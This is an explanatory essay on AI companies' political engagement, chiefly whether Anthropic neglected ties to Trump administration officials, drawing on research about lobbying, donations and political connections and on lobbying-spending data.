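# Political Engagement by AI Companies, and the Charge That Safety-Focused Labs Neglected It

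## What AI companies need from government, and who decides

Political engagement by AI companies is the work they do to get officials and political parties to know, trust and listen to them. It includes lobbying, hiring, donations, meetings and public argument. Safety-focused labs are companies that build the most advanced AI and present reducing its dangers as a main purpose. Their critics say they relied on good arguments to win and neglected the people who make the decisions.

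The criticism that safety-focused labs neglected politics is mostly about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers and publish safety frameworks, so the "safety-focused" label marks a difference of emphasis, and Anthropic relies on it most. In *Policy*, a public statement of its positions, Anthropic argues that industry alone should not govern such a fast-moving technology. It asks for laws requiring developers to publish risk evaluations and bring in independent evaluators, and it backed state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some of its other requests, such as strict export controls on advanced chips, would hold back foreign competitors and so serve its business as well as its stated mission.

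Anthropic's positions put it at odds with part of President Trump's administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar" (the president's lead adviser on AI), accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. Days later Sacks added that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by citing the company's federal contracts, its public support for Trump's AI action plan, the former Trump officials on its payroll and a shared preference for a single national standard. Anthropic was therefore doing some political work before its two clashes with the government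 in 2026, one with the Pentagon over a contract and one over export controls on its models. The disagreement is about how much political work it did, and what kind.

### What the firms want, and how much room officials have

AI companies want five main things from the US government: contracts, export permission, favourable rules, permits for energy and land, and freedom to release their models. The more discretion officials have over each of these, meaning freedom to decide a case either way within the law, the more a firm depends on who those officials are.

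Federal agencies have moderate discretion when they award a contract and more before and after. Procurement law requires competition for most federal purchases and lets a losing bidder protest. But the agency decides what it needs, writes the requirements and weighs quality against price, and it can usually end a contract for its own convenience. It can also find that a supplier endangers national security, a step that became central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

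Officials have far more discretion over export permission. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department both writes the rules and grants the licences, and it can move fast. On 16 November 2026 it announced a 132-page rule on sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the department skipped the usual public notice and comment by citing a 2018 export law. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that chips sent there ran a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Firms with sales under way got 90 days to obtain the licences.

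Binding rules for AI come mostly from Congress and the state legislatures, where a single official can push for a rule but can't enact it alone. Many AI companies would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. In 2025 their allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the attempt failed during work on the budget bill. Where Congress has not acted, the executive branch has made its own arrangements. A White House task force formed in October 2026 has 120 days to complete its work. Its co-chair Scott Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately, and the administration has leaned on companies to police themselves with outside audits. Officials have wide discretion over such an arrangement because no statute sets its terms.

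Data centres need electricity, land and transmission lines. Anthropic, for one, wants faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects and quick approval of long-distance power lines. Local zoning boards, state utility commissions and several federal agencies each control some of these decisions. Statutes prescribe many of the steps, and opponents can sue. An official in Washington can speed up a review or open federal land to a project, but can seldom guarantee every approval it needs.

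The freedom to release a model became a political question only recently. The Commerce Department runs a nominally voluntary review of new models, and Curi's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put top models through it by October 2026. No federal statute sets out what a model must do to pass. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which showed that the department could force a model off the market without any new law. Of the five matters, this is the one where a company has the least to cite if an official refuses.

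### Why personal ties weigh more where rules are thin

When a statute lists the conditions for approval, a company needs to document that it meets them. If it does, even a hostile official has to approve the application or expect to lose in court. Without such a rule, the official must judge things that documents can't settle, such as whether the company describes its model's dangers honestly or will cooperate when something goes wrong. Officials who have to make such judgements quickly rely on people they already trust. This effect is stronger while the rules are unsettled, because the first few cases set the pattern for later ones, and the people who take part in those early discussions help shape it.

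Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2008) observed that research on corporate political strategy had focused on elected legislators, although other institutions often make policy. They also noted that regulated firms tend to be more politically active than unregulated ones.

In 2026, a company's concern about AI reached the cabinet through an official whom businesses already trusted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon dealt with him when it was worried about safety at Anthropic, although testing AI models is not directly his job, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. An unnamed source in the article said this was because private firms and operators of critical infrastructure trust him as "a sober actor". Bessent's interest in AI had grown partly out of threats to the payment systems that banks use to send money, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails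 helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

Access to a decision-maker, through a meeting or a call, does not guarantee the desired decision. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite six high-level sources on how the administration handled companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. Trump approved action in May, in August and again on 5 November 2026. In November he sided with Bessent, three other senior officials and Elon Musk, who argued for the controls, over Lutnick, who alone argued against them. Outside the Oval Office, by this account, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and six days later the controls were still not in place. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The wider chip rule followed on 16 November.

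If the sources are right, an official who controls the paperwork can use that discretion to delay even a decision the president has made. Lutnick's reasons for resisting are less clear. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* covered critics who ask whether his friendship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, weakened oversight. But Huang had also persuaded Lutnick and Trump that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on American technology and discourages it from developing its own. Friendship and persuasion would have led to the same conduct here, and the accounts of unnamed sources are not enough to distinguish between them.

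### The ways a firm can approach officials

In management research, *Corporate political strategy formulation* (Hillman and Hitt, 1999) distinguishes three generic political strategies: information, financial incentives and constituency building.

A firm using an information strategy gives decision-makers facts, research and arguments. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which proposes what governments should require of developers of the most capable models, is a clear example. Financial incentives are money, or something worth money, for politicians and parties. For example, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's 2025 inauguration. Constituency building influences politicians indirectly, through the voters, customers or employees whose support they need. Anthropic's public promise to cover the electricity price increases caused by its data centres is an example, because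 households that fear higher bills complain to elected officials.

Hillman and Hitt also distinguished firms that act alone from firms that act together. Anthropic wrote its framework alone but also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Their remaining distinction, between transactional and relational approaches, matters most for the charge of neglect. A transactional firm approaches officials only when an issue arises. Kallias (2025), in *Friendships to Perish and Friendships to Cherish*, describes the financial version as short-term contributions, tied to one issue, in exchange for a well-defined benefit such as a tax abatement or a regulatory exemption. A relational firm builds lasting ties before it needs anything in particular.

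Huang's standing with Trump and Lutnick is the obvious example of a relational approach in AI. A transactional example is the technical meetings that Anthropic's leaders held with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in the summer of 2026, after the export controls had already taken the company's models offline. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, mention these meetings in a report on Cairncross's departure. One round of emergency talks does not show that Anthropic's whole approach was transactional, and the company had hired former Trump officials well before then. In Hillman and Hitt's terms, critics claim that safety-focused labs put their effort into providing information and too little into building lasting ties.

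### The officials, and how quickly they changed

A lasting tie is a tie to a person, and the people who run American AI policy changed several times in 2026.

| Official | What they controlled or influenced | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI agenda, as AI czar | Moved early in 2026 to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI agenda, alongside Sacks | Planned to leave by the end of June |
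| Howard Lutnick | Export controls; the government's testing of models | Commerce secretary; issued the chip rule in mid-November |
| Scott Bessent | No formal AI remit; trust of banks and industry; AI talks with China | Treasury secretary and member of the AI task force |
| Susie Wiles | The president's staff; coordination between departments | Left the White House post for Trump's political operation |
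| Pete Hegseth | Military contracts and supplier designations | Defense secretary |
| Sean Cairncross | Cybersecurity policy across the government | Replaced by an acting director in November |
| Jay Clayton | Intelligence agencies | Director of national intelligence and, since October, AI czar |

Sacks and Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, had been the main architects of the administration's approach. By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and influence had passed to a looser group of cabinet members and aides. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued the two men's efforts to have federal law override state AI laws. Standing within the group could change in a week. Axios' sources said Lutnick had nearly fallen out of favour before his export controls on Anthropic put him at the centre of policy. They called Bessent a more reasonable counterpart for the company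 than Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for it. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over how involved the Treasury should be in AI.

Accounts of Wiles's role differ. In June Axios wrote that she had not usually been involved in day-to-day AI policy, though she had helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after she had left the post, described her as the White House's undisputed coordinator of AI policy for the previous eight months. Her role may have grown over the summer, or the outlets' sources may have viewed it differently.

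Two camps had formed by October. Curi placed Bessent and Wiles among those who encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among those wary of new regulation and of slowing model development. The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) reported that Trump had ruled Bessent out for the role on 25 September, preferring to keep him at the Treasury. Trump gave the role to Clayton and made him head of the new task force, whose members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Published accounts leave the task force's leadership unclear. Curi interviewed Kupor as its co-chair, while Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as Clayton's partner.

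The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections. Within days Trump announced that Stephen Miller, then deputy chief of staff, would take over from Wiles on 9 November, as Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*. Cairncross left next. Isenstadt and Curi heard that he left on friendly terms, to give the White House time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate, but Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relayed reports that Miller had pushed him out for lack of credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, had left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

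Pentagon officials were floating names to replace Hegseth as defense secretary by 6 November, according to Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Officials Float Names of Hegseth’s Replacement*. He still held the post on 1 December, when Myers (2026), in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, reported on his orders to the services.

This turnover makes a relationship with any single official less valuable to a company. Wiles had helped restore Anthropic's contact with the White House, and Cairncross had dealt with Anthropic's leaders through the summer. By the end of November, neither still held the post that had made the connection useful. Firms close to the administration face another change in January 2027, when Democrats take over the congressional committees that write AI bills and can question officials about their dealings with the industry.

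## What research shows about the value of political connections

A tie to an official could get a company a meeting it would not otherwise have had. It could change a decision, such as who wins a contract or how strictly an agency enforces a rule. Or it could protect the company from punishment when someone in government is angry with it. Researchers have good evidence on meetings, weaker evidence on decisions and very little on punishment. The main studies cover Congress, banks, trade policy and large listed companies, and none deals specifically with AI companies.

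### Why connected firms are hard to compare with others

Companies choose whether to seek political connections, and those that do already differ from the rest. Brown and Huang used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between federal officials and executives of S&P 1500 companies (a broad index of American listed firms) from 2009 through 2015. In a given year, about 11% of the companies had an executive who visited, but those companies made up about 40% of the total market value. They also spent more on lobbying, held more government contracts, had larger market shares and had given more to Barack Obama's campaigns. If such companies later win contracts, the reason could be their size or their record as suppliers rather than their connections.

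Simple comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of political donations, as Kalla and Broockman (2016) explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. If groups give to politicians who already agree with them, donations and favours will be correlated even when the money changes nothing. But donations that work can look useless if groups give to politicians whose support is in doubt, because those politicians were less friendly from the start. Similarly, an AI company in trouble with an administration has the most reason to hire lobbyists, so a simple comparison could make lobbying look harmful.

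### Getting a meeting

Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. The group had recruited about a dozen of its own members near each district office, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar representatives and picked one office in each set at random. The email to that office described the visitors as "active political donors". The other two offices received the same email, except that it described the visitors as "concerned constituents".

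The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to a meeting in 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%), against 3 of the other 127 (2.4%). With somewhat less senior staff included, the shares were 18.8% and 5.5%. Differences that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress alone was less certain (p = 0.07). The donors met with more senior people but did not get more meetings overall. 51.6% of offices gave them one, against 56.7% for constituents.

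The emails did not suggest that anyone had given to the representative in question, so a past donation to that member can't be the whole explanation. Offices may have hoped for a future donation, or taken the donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman think large donors, who often hand over cheques and get to know legislators personally, are unlikely to gain less from donating than these visitors did. The experiment can't show what the meetings achieved. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

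In another field experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five large states complied with freedom of information requests. They found no evidence that donors had greater access. Local governments differ from Congress in many ways, but an especially relevant difference here is that officials have a legal duty to answer records requests and no duty to grant meetings. Donor status may help only when officials can refuse a request.

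### What clients pay lobbyists for

Companies can also get access by hiring someone who used to work for the decision-maker. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied how much of such a person's value comes from the connection and how much from skill. They looked at how the revenue of former congressional staff working for lobbying firms changed when their old boss left Congress. A lobbyist's expertise stays the same when a senator retires, so a sudden fall in revenue suggests that clients were paying for the connection.

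One study used half-yearly disclosure reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists whose former bosses left Congress with lobbyists whose former bosses, of the same party and chamber, stayed. Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left. For the typical lobbyist, this was about $182,000 a year, counting the full value of contracts that several lobbyists might share. Revenue had not been falling before the departure, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss was larger when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee (36%) or the Appropriations Committee (31%). The study found no significant loss for lobbyists whose former boss had sat on neither committee, or, on average, for those who lost ties to House members.

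Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that clients got a return on their money. They inferred that clients expected one because clients kept paying for connected people, but the clients could be wrong. The study does estimate how much of a connection's value disappears when the official leaves, as several did in 2026.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covered the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. The paper counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they had donated to, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyists connected to that legislator tended to switch from health to defence too. Lobbyists valued for their knowledge of health policy would have had little reason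 to switch.

Expertise still mattered. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own side, but they were more willing to deal with someone from the other party if that person was an expert. Clients paid extra for both expertise and connections, though more consistently for connections. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more while it was in power. But Bertrand and colleagues found no rise in specialists' earnings when their issue became urgent in Congress, because lobbyists without a specialty took on the extra work.

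A high price is a sign of scarcity, so expertise could influence officials a great deal and still be cheap because many people can supply it. The relative value of expertise and connections may also be different for an AI company. It already employs people who understand its models better than any lobbyist could, so it is more likely to lack connections and have to hire people who have them.

### Changing a decision

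Two older theories of lobbying assume that lobbyists change legislators' positions, either by trading contributions for votes or by persuading legislators with information. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that neither fits what lobbyists do. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, avoid their opponents and only occasionally approach the undecided. Hall and Deardorff also cite an analysis of farm groups' donations that implies an oddly low price for a vote, $180 in extra contributions during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 in 1990. They judged the evidence for vote-buying mixed at best.

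In Hall and Deardorff's theory, the aim of lobbying is "not to change legislators' minds but to assist natural allies". A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft text, find cosponsors, negotiate and prepare for hearings. Legislators have limited time and staff, and each cares about several issues. A lobbyist who supplies analysis, draft language and news of other offices' plans reduces the time and staff a legislator needs to work on the lobbyist's issue, so the legislator does more on it without changing any opinion. Hall and Deardorff call this help a subsidy. They accept that lobbyists do sometimes try to persuade, under conditions they consider uncommon.

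If this theory is right, a company with technical knowledge but few political allies is in a weak position. Its analysis helps officials who already share its goals but does little to persuade others. A safety-focused lab would gain most by finding sympathetic people inside a hostile party and making their work easier. The theory is about legislators, however, and cabinet officials have whole departments to do their analysis. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also thought their results fitted the theory poorly. If lobbying only supplied expertise to allies, clients would have less reason to pay so much for a former aide's connections.

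Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, tested the subsidy theory on American tariffs from 1989 to 2016. Their model treats the tariff on an industry as a weighted average of the tariffs that each congressional district would prefer:

τ = ω₁t₁ + ω₂t₂ + … + ω_D t_D

Here t₁ is the tariff that best suits the first district, and ω₁ is its legislator's weight in making policy. The weights sum to one. Lobbying raises the ω of a legislator who already wants the tariff by giving that office more resources, but it does not change any t. The legislator can also use those resources for other industries in the district, so an industry should get higher tariffs if it shares districts with large industries that lobby heavily, even if it lobbies little itself.

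The data fit this prediction. Serlin and You measured how much each industry's locations overlapped with those of large industries that were likely to lobby. A two-standard-deviation increase in that overlap was associated with tariffs that were higher by 17% or 24% of the average level, depending on how they measured tariffs. They got similar estimates from the redrawing of district boundaries, which changes which industries share a district even if no factory moves.

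Their result also helps explain why earlier studies found such small effects. Those studies compared industries that lobbied with industries that did not, and concluded that policymakers gave over seventy times more weight to general welfare than to contributions. If lobbying also helps industries that do not lobby, the comparison understates its effect. Something similar could happen with AI. If one company helps a senator pass a federal standard that overrides state laws, its rivals get the same standard without lobbying for it. A comparison of the companies would then show no benefit from lobbying, even though the lobbying had changed the law.

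Specialists have not yet settled how much lobbying affects government policy. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists this question among the main unresolved problems of method.

The executive branch now makes most decisions about AI companies, and the most direct evidence on the value of access to it comes from company visits to the White House. Brown and Huang found that a visiting company's shares rose on average 0.38% more than expected from one day before a meeting to ten days after it. The figure was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent and 0.27% for the rest. After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, shares of companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70% worse over three days than those of similar companies without it.

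Share prices reflect only what investors expect, so Brown and Huang also matched companies that had visited with similar companies that had not, and compared them before and after the meetings. Visitors' government contracts increased relative to the others', and there were signs that regulators treated them more favourably. This is evidence that access goes together with favourable decisions, but the study was not an experiment, and matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. A company may send its chief executive to Washington because a contract is already close, in which case the visit did not cause the contract. The losses after the election could likewise reflect a change in policies that had favoured certain companies, as well as the loss of access.

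### Ties to one official in a crisis

On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Geithner was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and knew many bankers. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) uses the leak to estimate how much investors valued a connection to him. It counts a financial firm as connected if its executives appeared in his official diary or sat on a non-profit board with him. A cruder measure counts firms with headquarters in New York.

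Connected firms' shares gained about 6% relative to other financial firms after the first full trading day and about 12% after ten. When Geithner's unpaid taxes threatened his confirmation in January 2009, the connected firms' shares fell relative to the others, though the estimates for that episode are less precise. Firms with ties to the other candidates for the job did not gain from his nomination. Because the government rescued Citigroup on the same weekend, Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis without Citigroup and the firms whose shares moved most closely with it. The result held, but that left only 12 firms connected through the diary and eight through boards.

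They found no similar effect for other recent Treasury secretaries. Goldman Sachs shares fell slightly more than the market when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, got the job in 2006. An earlier study they cite put the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney at zero. They argue that late 2008 was different because it combined an emergency with very wide discretion for officials. Congress had just created a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Treasury decided which banks received money by criteria that few outsiders understood. In such conditions officials turn to people they know, and Geithner later filled his senior posts largely from his own circle, much of it on Wall Street.

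AI policy in 2026 has some of the same features, especially the Commerce Department's wide discretion over the release of models. This suggests that political connections should be worth more to AI companies now than to most industries in most years, and should lose value if Congress writes detailed rules. But investors may have overestimated the value of the connection to Geithner. In 2009 and 2010, connected firms were no more profitable than others, and their market value relative to their assets was no higher. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that the connection may have worked like insurance against a deeper collapse that never came, which is possible but hard to disprove.

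### Avoiding punishment

These studies barely address the benefit Anthropic's critics most often have in mind, which is protection from an angry official. Brown and Huang's finding on regulation comes closest because it concerns gentler treatment by agencies, but ordinary enforcement differs from retaliation after a public quarrel. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from specified government work. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* called this step unprecedented for a Silicon Valley company. Researchers using data from 2008 or 2015 could not have measured protection against it.

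A proper test of whether connections protect companies would need many companies that had offended an administration, some with friends inside it and some without. There are few such cases, and the successes are hard to see because when a cabinet member talks a colleague out of punishing a company, usually neither of them announces it. Companies with close ties may also be the ones that give officials what they ask for, so when one escapes punishment, it is unclear whether its friends protected it or it had never refused a request.

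### What engagement has to achieve to pay for itself

To see how much the missing evidence matters, suppose political engagement costs a company a hypothetical $10 million a year. The spending pays for itself if the increase it produces in the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by the value of that outcome, is at least $10 million.

| What is at stake | Value | Change in probability that repays $10 million |
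|---|---|---|
| A government contract, counted at its full price | $200 million | 5 percentage points |
| The same contract, counted at a 20% profit | $40 million | 25 percentage points |
| Company value at risk in a dispute | $60 billion | about 0.017 percentage points |
| The same dispute, if it would destroy a tenth of that value | $6 billion | about 0.17 percentage points |

The $60 billion figure comes from Axios, which reported that Anthropic had raised that much from investors and described the money as at risk in the Pentagon dispute. It is not a valuation of the company, and losing a contract would hardly wipe out the full amount. Even in the last row, which allows for a partial loss, the required change is tiny.

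Spending on lobbying to win a single contract is risky. A company would have to believe that its lobbyists could raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, or by 25 if it counts only the profit, and no study shows that they can. When a dispute threatens the whole company, almost any real effect would justify the spending. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, the word "donors" raised the chance of a senior meeting by ten points. If only one such meeting in a hundred changed a decision, the gain would be 0.1 points, which is six times what the $60 billion case requires but a fiftieth of what the $200 million contract requires.

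The expense is therefore rarely a good reason for a large AI company to stay out of politics. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any expense if the stake were big enough, even one that achieves nothing. Nobody could check an effect of 0.017 points, since detecting it would take millions of comparable cases. So a company has to judge whether engagement helps at all, and it might not. If officials see a newly hired lobbyist as a sign of weakness, or a donation as insincere, the change in probability is zero or negative, and the spending isn't worthwhile, however large the stake.

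The calculation also leaves out non-financial harms. A safety-focused lab asks governments and the public to believe what it says about the dangers of its own products. If it softens a warning to keep an official's goodwill, people have less reason to believe the next one, and the official loses a source of honest advice. Employees who joined for the company's stated mission may leave. Closeness to one administration can also hurt a company under the next, and the fall in the shares of companies with access to the Obama White House suggests that investors expected some such loss in 2016. For a company worth tens of billions of dollars, a small loss of trust among customers or in the other political party could easily cost more than the $10 million.

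## Hiring insiders and paying lobbyists

A company that lacks political connections can gain them by hiring well-connected people for its policy staff, paying the lobbying firms they work for, electing them to its board or giving them seats on an advisory council. The charge that Anthropic neglected politics depends partly on whom it hired and even more on when, because Republicans who joined after its dispute with the Pentagon began could not have helped prevent it.

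### What each arrangement provides

In-house policy staff know the company's products and plans, and they deal with the same officials on issue after issue. They can explain a model's risks to committee staff, draft legislation and warn executives when a decision will cause trouble in Washington. However, a small team can know only a limited number of officials.

A company can hire an outside lobbying firm for contacts it has not had time to make. It can also hire one firm for each party and drop either when power shifts. Avenue Solutions, which had just registered to represent Anthropic in early 2026, advertises "well-established relationships with Democratic Members and their staff", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Companies have many firms to choose from. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a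 count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025.

The drawback of hiring outside lobbying firms is that they have other clients. In *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, Sullivan, Sunderland and colleagues (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked at firms that represented at least two of the six. Such a firm can hardly lobby for one client against another, and Anthropic disagrees with several of these companies about regulation.

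A politically connected director has more power over a company's decisions than a lobbyist does. Directors share legal responsibility for the company and help choose its chief executive, so a former official on the board has a say in decisions such as whether to refuse a contract. A lobbyist usually has to defend such a decision after others have made it.

Members of an advisory council have no such authority. They give advice, make introductions and vouch for the company in public. Josh Hodges, a former national security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson, sat on Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. In March 2026 he told Fox News that Anthropic was "putting America first" and was not a "woke company". His word is weak evidence because he advised the company, but a conservative audience was more likely to accept these claims from him than from Dario Amodei,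 who had endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

### Meta's and OpenAI's insiders

Meta gave Republicans top jobs. In January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration, it replaced Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, with Joel Kaplan as head of global affairs. Kaplan had been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became the company's president in January 2026. Her husband, Dave McCormick, is a Republican senator.

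Kaplan, a Republican, had worked at Meta since 2011, through most of Obama's presidency and all of Biden's. Meta could promote a trusted Republican within weeks of the 2024 election because it had kept him on staff while his party was out of power. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had no one who had worked there that long.

OpenAI's best-known political hire is Chris Lehane, a Democrat who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and was later Al Gore's press secretary. He joined in 2024 and took charge of global affairs. OpenAI looked for Republican contacts through outside firms. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Lobby Expands* (2024) reports that the company had 15 contract lobbyists in the first half of 2024, up from three in 2023, including Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator.

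OpenAI got along with the Trump administration in 2025 despite Lehane's background. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* counted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the Republicans' AI allies because he had recently accompanied Trump to the Middle East. An administration may care less about the party of a company's lobbyists than about what its chief executive does in public.

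### Anthropic's hires before and after the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most prominent recruits from government in early 2025 were Democrats. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House, joined in March to run its Beneficial Deployments programme. Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology and national security policy on Biden's National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company. Benjamin Merkel, one of Biden's liaisons to the Senate, became its legislative analyst. They had useful knowledge of AI policy, but their party had just lost the White House and the Senate, and Republicans already held the House.

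Anthropic also had Republicans working for it, some of whom had started well before its dispute with the Pentagon. Reports of friction between the two appeared in late January 2026, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February.

| Person or firm | Republican connection | Role at Anthropic | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquia Group | Founded by Republican lobbyists | Outside lobbying firm | From March 2023 |
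| Roy Blunt | Former senator from Missouri | Advisory council | August 2025 |
| Continental Strategy | Founded by Republican lobbyists | Outside lobbying firm | By autumn 2025 |
| Mary Croghan | First Trump administration; Republican committee staff | In-house lobbyist | Before mid-February 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | Director | 13 February 2026 |
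| Jared Powell | Staff of two Republican members of the House | Policy staff | In post by March 2026 |
| Leah Graham | George W. Bush administration; Republican National Committee | Policy staff | In post by March 2026 |
| Josh Hodges | Adviser to the House speaker | Advisory council | In post by March 2026 |
| Ballard Partners | Firm of Brian Ballard, a Trump fundraiser | Outside lobbying firm | Probably after the designation |

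Liddell is the hardest to classify. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) reported his appointment in the context of the company's quarrel with David Sacks the previous October. Anthropic appointed him two weeks before the designation but after the first reports of trouble with the Pentagon. Companies usually take months to choose a director, so Anthropic probably approached him earlier. Either way, he had very little time to make a difference.

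The Washington Examiner's earlier account of Anthropic's lobbying firms does not mention Ballard Partners, which suggests that Anthropic hired the firm later. Ballard once employed Susie Wiles, who was White House chief of staff when the dispute began.

The claim that Anthropic had no Republicans before it needed them is therefore false. By early 2026 it had paid the two Republican-founded firms a total of nearly $1 million, against about $250,000 for Tower 19, a firm aligned with Democrats. A narrower criticism is better supported, which is that Anthropic had hired people who knew the Republican Party but few who were close to the officials running AI policy in 2025. Its Republicans came from Congress, the Bush administration or Trump's first term, while those officials were mostly newcomers from Silicon Valley, such as Sacks and Sriram Krishnan.

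Anthropic made its next senior appointment in March 2026, days after the designation, when it named Sarah Heck head of public policy. She had served on Obama's National Security Council, and in 2020 she had posted the hashtag "#DumpTrump". The conservatives who criticised the appointment included Katie Miller, whose husband, Stephen Miller, took over from Wiles at the White House in November.

### Lobbying spending, and what the law reveals

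The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly reports. These list the money involved, the issues and bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the individual lobbyists. Lobbyists must also disclose relevant government jobs they have held in the past 20 years. The table gives the sums that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia reported, in millions of dollars.

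| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 8.0 | 0.94 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.62 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 | 6.0 | 1.25 |

In 2025, the year before the dispute, Anthropic spent about $3.1 million on lobbying and OpenAI about $3.0 million. OpenAI's nonprofit arm spent another $150,000 in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), so the two companies' totals were almost equal. Measured by its lobbying budget, Anthropic did not neglect Washington any more than its closest rival did. Meta spent more than eight times as much as either, but it was also lobbying on children's online safety, privacy and digital taxes, so the gap is weak evidence of how hard it worked on AI.

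Anthropic's lobbying spending fell by about a sixth in the last quarter of 2025, which looks like poor timing because it came just after the company's public quarrel with Sacks and just before the Pentagon dispute. Nvidia and OpenAI also spent less that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), so the fall may not reflect a decision by Anthropic to withdraw.

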